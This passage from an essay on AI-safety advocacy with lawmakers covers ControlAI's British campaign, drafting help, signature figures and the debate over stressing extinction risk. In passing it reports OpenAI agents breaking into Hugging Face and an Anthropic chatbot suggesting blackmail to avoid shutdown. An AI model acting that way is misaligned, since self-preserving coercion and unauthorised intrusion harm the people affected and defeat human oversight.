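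The SAFE AI Act, one of the three serious proposals of December, started with broader support. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs released it as a discussion draft with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. But Maloy's sponsorship doesn't guarantee any other votes. If she never speaks for the bill and none of her colleagues join her, advocates should count her as one vote rather than as evidence of Republican support.

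An executive order needs no sponsors, which is part of its appeal when time seems short. But nobody in the other party has a reason to defend it. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI when he took office.

### Supply drafting and evidence

Lobbyists spend much of their time with lawmakers who already agree with them. Richard Hall, a political scientist, and Alan Deardorff, an economist, offered an explanation in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). A legislator, they noted, supports far more causes than she has time to work on. A lobbyist who gives her research, draft clauses and news of how colleagues will vote reduces the time and effort that one of those causes takes, so she does more for it without changing her opinion of it.

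On this theory, advocates should spend little time on firm opponents, who have no use for help with a bill they want to defeat, and more on members who will use that help. One meeting with an opponent is still worthwhile, because it can reveal what the opponent would accept. In the invented committee, advocates would learn from such a meeting that one of the six opponents wanted incident reports.

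This kind of help is probably very useful in Britain, where an MP may have only two to five staff to cover every subject. According to its campaign page, ControlAI wrote a complete bill with parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office. It also helped Alex Sobel draft an amendment to a cybersecurity bill in March 2026. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency that threatened national security or large-scale loss of life. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it.

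Hall and Deardorff's theory assumes that legislators already know what they think. Many British parliamentarians had no opinion on superintelligence before ControlAI wrote to them, so its first meetings were partly a search for allies it could then help. Helping allies also can't produce a majority by itself. If the eight supporters on the committee work twice as hard but persuade nobody, they still lose 13 to 8. Their extra effort matters most if they use it to persuade undecided colleagues.

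Companies help their allies too, and they have far more staff. British ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with industry in the five quarters to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The comparison is slightly unfair because ControlAI mostly approached backbenchers, but ministers control most of what becomes law in Britain.

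Poor drafting can give opponents an easy way to reject a bill. ControlAI's bill, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. This definition usefully avoids a computing threshold, which would soon go out of date. But a company might not be able to tell whether a model fits the definition until the model exists, and CalChamber found the same problem in an early draft of SB 1047. The bill tries to deal with this by letting the government monitor and restrict "precursors", so it needs to define those clearly too.

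Evidence can also fail when an advocate claims to know more than he does. García Martínez recommends that advocates tell lawmakers how certain a claim is and say when a question is outside their expertise. She thinks confidence impresses lawmakers less than people expect, since everyone who comes to persuade them sounds sure. A staff member who catches one exaggeration may stop sending questions, and advocates may never learn why.

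### Return after a refusal

A lawmaker may refuse to support a bill because of its sponsor, its timing or a single clause, so it helps to ask which. A member who votes against audits may later accept incident reports. Events can also change a lawmaker's mind. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a group that had parted from a senator on good terms could call her office the same day, while one that had denounced her in a press release would have to rebuild the relationship first.

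Staying on good terms with lawmakers depends partly on small things. One day in Parliament, an MP offered to fetch coffee for García Martínez and a colleague before a meeting that was already running late. She declined because of the queue, but her colleague accepted. The colleague later explained that people who only have time for their talking points seem to want nothing but a signature. If a lawmaker's office won't arrange a second meeting, the first may have left that impression.

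Advocates need not change course after every negative response. When ControlAI first showed its statement to MPs and their staff, it was told that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits that she sometimes believed this. She now asks how many people have given the same advice, and she wants much more evidence to drop a central claim than to change a detail.

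### What ControlAI achieved in Britain

By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The group had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the parliamentarians it met who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. These figures come from ControlAI, and the analysts who published them belong to a group that works with it. The rate also covers only parliamentarians who agreed to meet, so it would probably be lower among all members.

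The analysts consider ControlAI's campaign one of the fastest of its kind. It recruited about 70 Westminster members a year, with roughly three people briefing politicians on a subject that was new to most of them. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, has recruited about 45 a year since 2020. But another campaign in the comparison, which Friends of the Earth began in 2005 to get a binding climate law, went further. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs eventually signed a motion in support, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI has much less public pressure behind it, and it estimates that constituents' emails produced only five to ten of its signatures.

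Sobel introduced the bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers who support ControlAI, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it. The government declined, saying the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, and this one was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

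The government also rejected a "kill switch" amendment from Lord Clement-Jones. It argued that blocking AI models in Britain wouldn't stop people building or misusing them elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*. Advocates had a partial answer, since the September letter had also asked Burnham to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

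Government policy then moved in their direction, though it stopped short of the ban that ControlAI wants. In October ministers proposed a clause that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and impose sanctions on those that refused. Smith (2026) complained in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Parliament would have hardly any time to examine the clause. On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

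It is hard to say how much of this ControlAI caused. Burnham had shown little interest in AI when he took office in July. Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* attribute his change of mind to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a warning letter from the government's own AI Security Institute. Those events better explain the timing, because ControlAI had already been briefing parliamentarians for two years. Its work may still have helped by giving him a Parliament in which dozens of members had already asked for something similar. ControlAI has a stronger claim to credit for the amendment and the bill, since it helped write both.

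### Extinction, nearer harms, or whatever pleases the listener

ControlAI tells lawmakers directly that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing development would do nothing about that threat. If he is right, an advocate who wants to prevent extinction but talks only about deepfakes might get a law on deepfakes and be no closer to that goal.

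García Martínez's case for plain speech is more practical. Lawmakers talk to one another, so a group that changes its story for each party will eventually lose the trust of both. She tells advocates not to make arguments that others can't repeat. If an MP backs a bill for a reason that its authors don't believe, the MP will also struggle to defend it when a journalist asks what those authors really want.

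But the signatures don't show that the word "extinction" persuades anyone. The statement's first sentence says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction, which is true whatever the signatory believes about that risk. The statement then praises specialised AI and asks the government to keep a promise to regulate the most powerful systems. A cautious MP could agree with all of that while thinking extinction very unlikely.

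Advocates also have good reasons to begin with nearer harms. Messages about extinction did worst in the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues. Most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Advocates who present extinction as settled science therefore misrepresent expert opinion to lawmakers. They can honestly say that they think the risk is serious, that some leading researchers agree, and that many others don't.

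Concern about immediate harms can lead lawmakers to consider larger ones. García Martínez noticed that sexualised deepfakes made some parliamentarians wonder whether existing laws were adequate, and then want to understand the technology better. Advocates can start with immediate harms without deceiving anyone, provided they answer truthfully when asked what else worries them.

Material made for a mass audience can cause trouble in meetings with lawmakers. The YouTuber Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper. It then drew 10 million views. A legislator's assistant who watches the video and reads the paper may wonder what else the movement has played up to get attention.

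In May 2025, Leicht warned in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* that transparent political opportunism can hurt frontier AI policy with both parties. Moral reframing can turn into that kind of opportunism. An advocate can fairly discuss China first with a senator who cares about China, but if he privately wants a treaty with Beijing, he shouldn't tell her that the bill will help America win the race to superintelligence. If she later reads what he told a Democrat about the same bill, the facts should be the same even if the emphasis is different.
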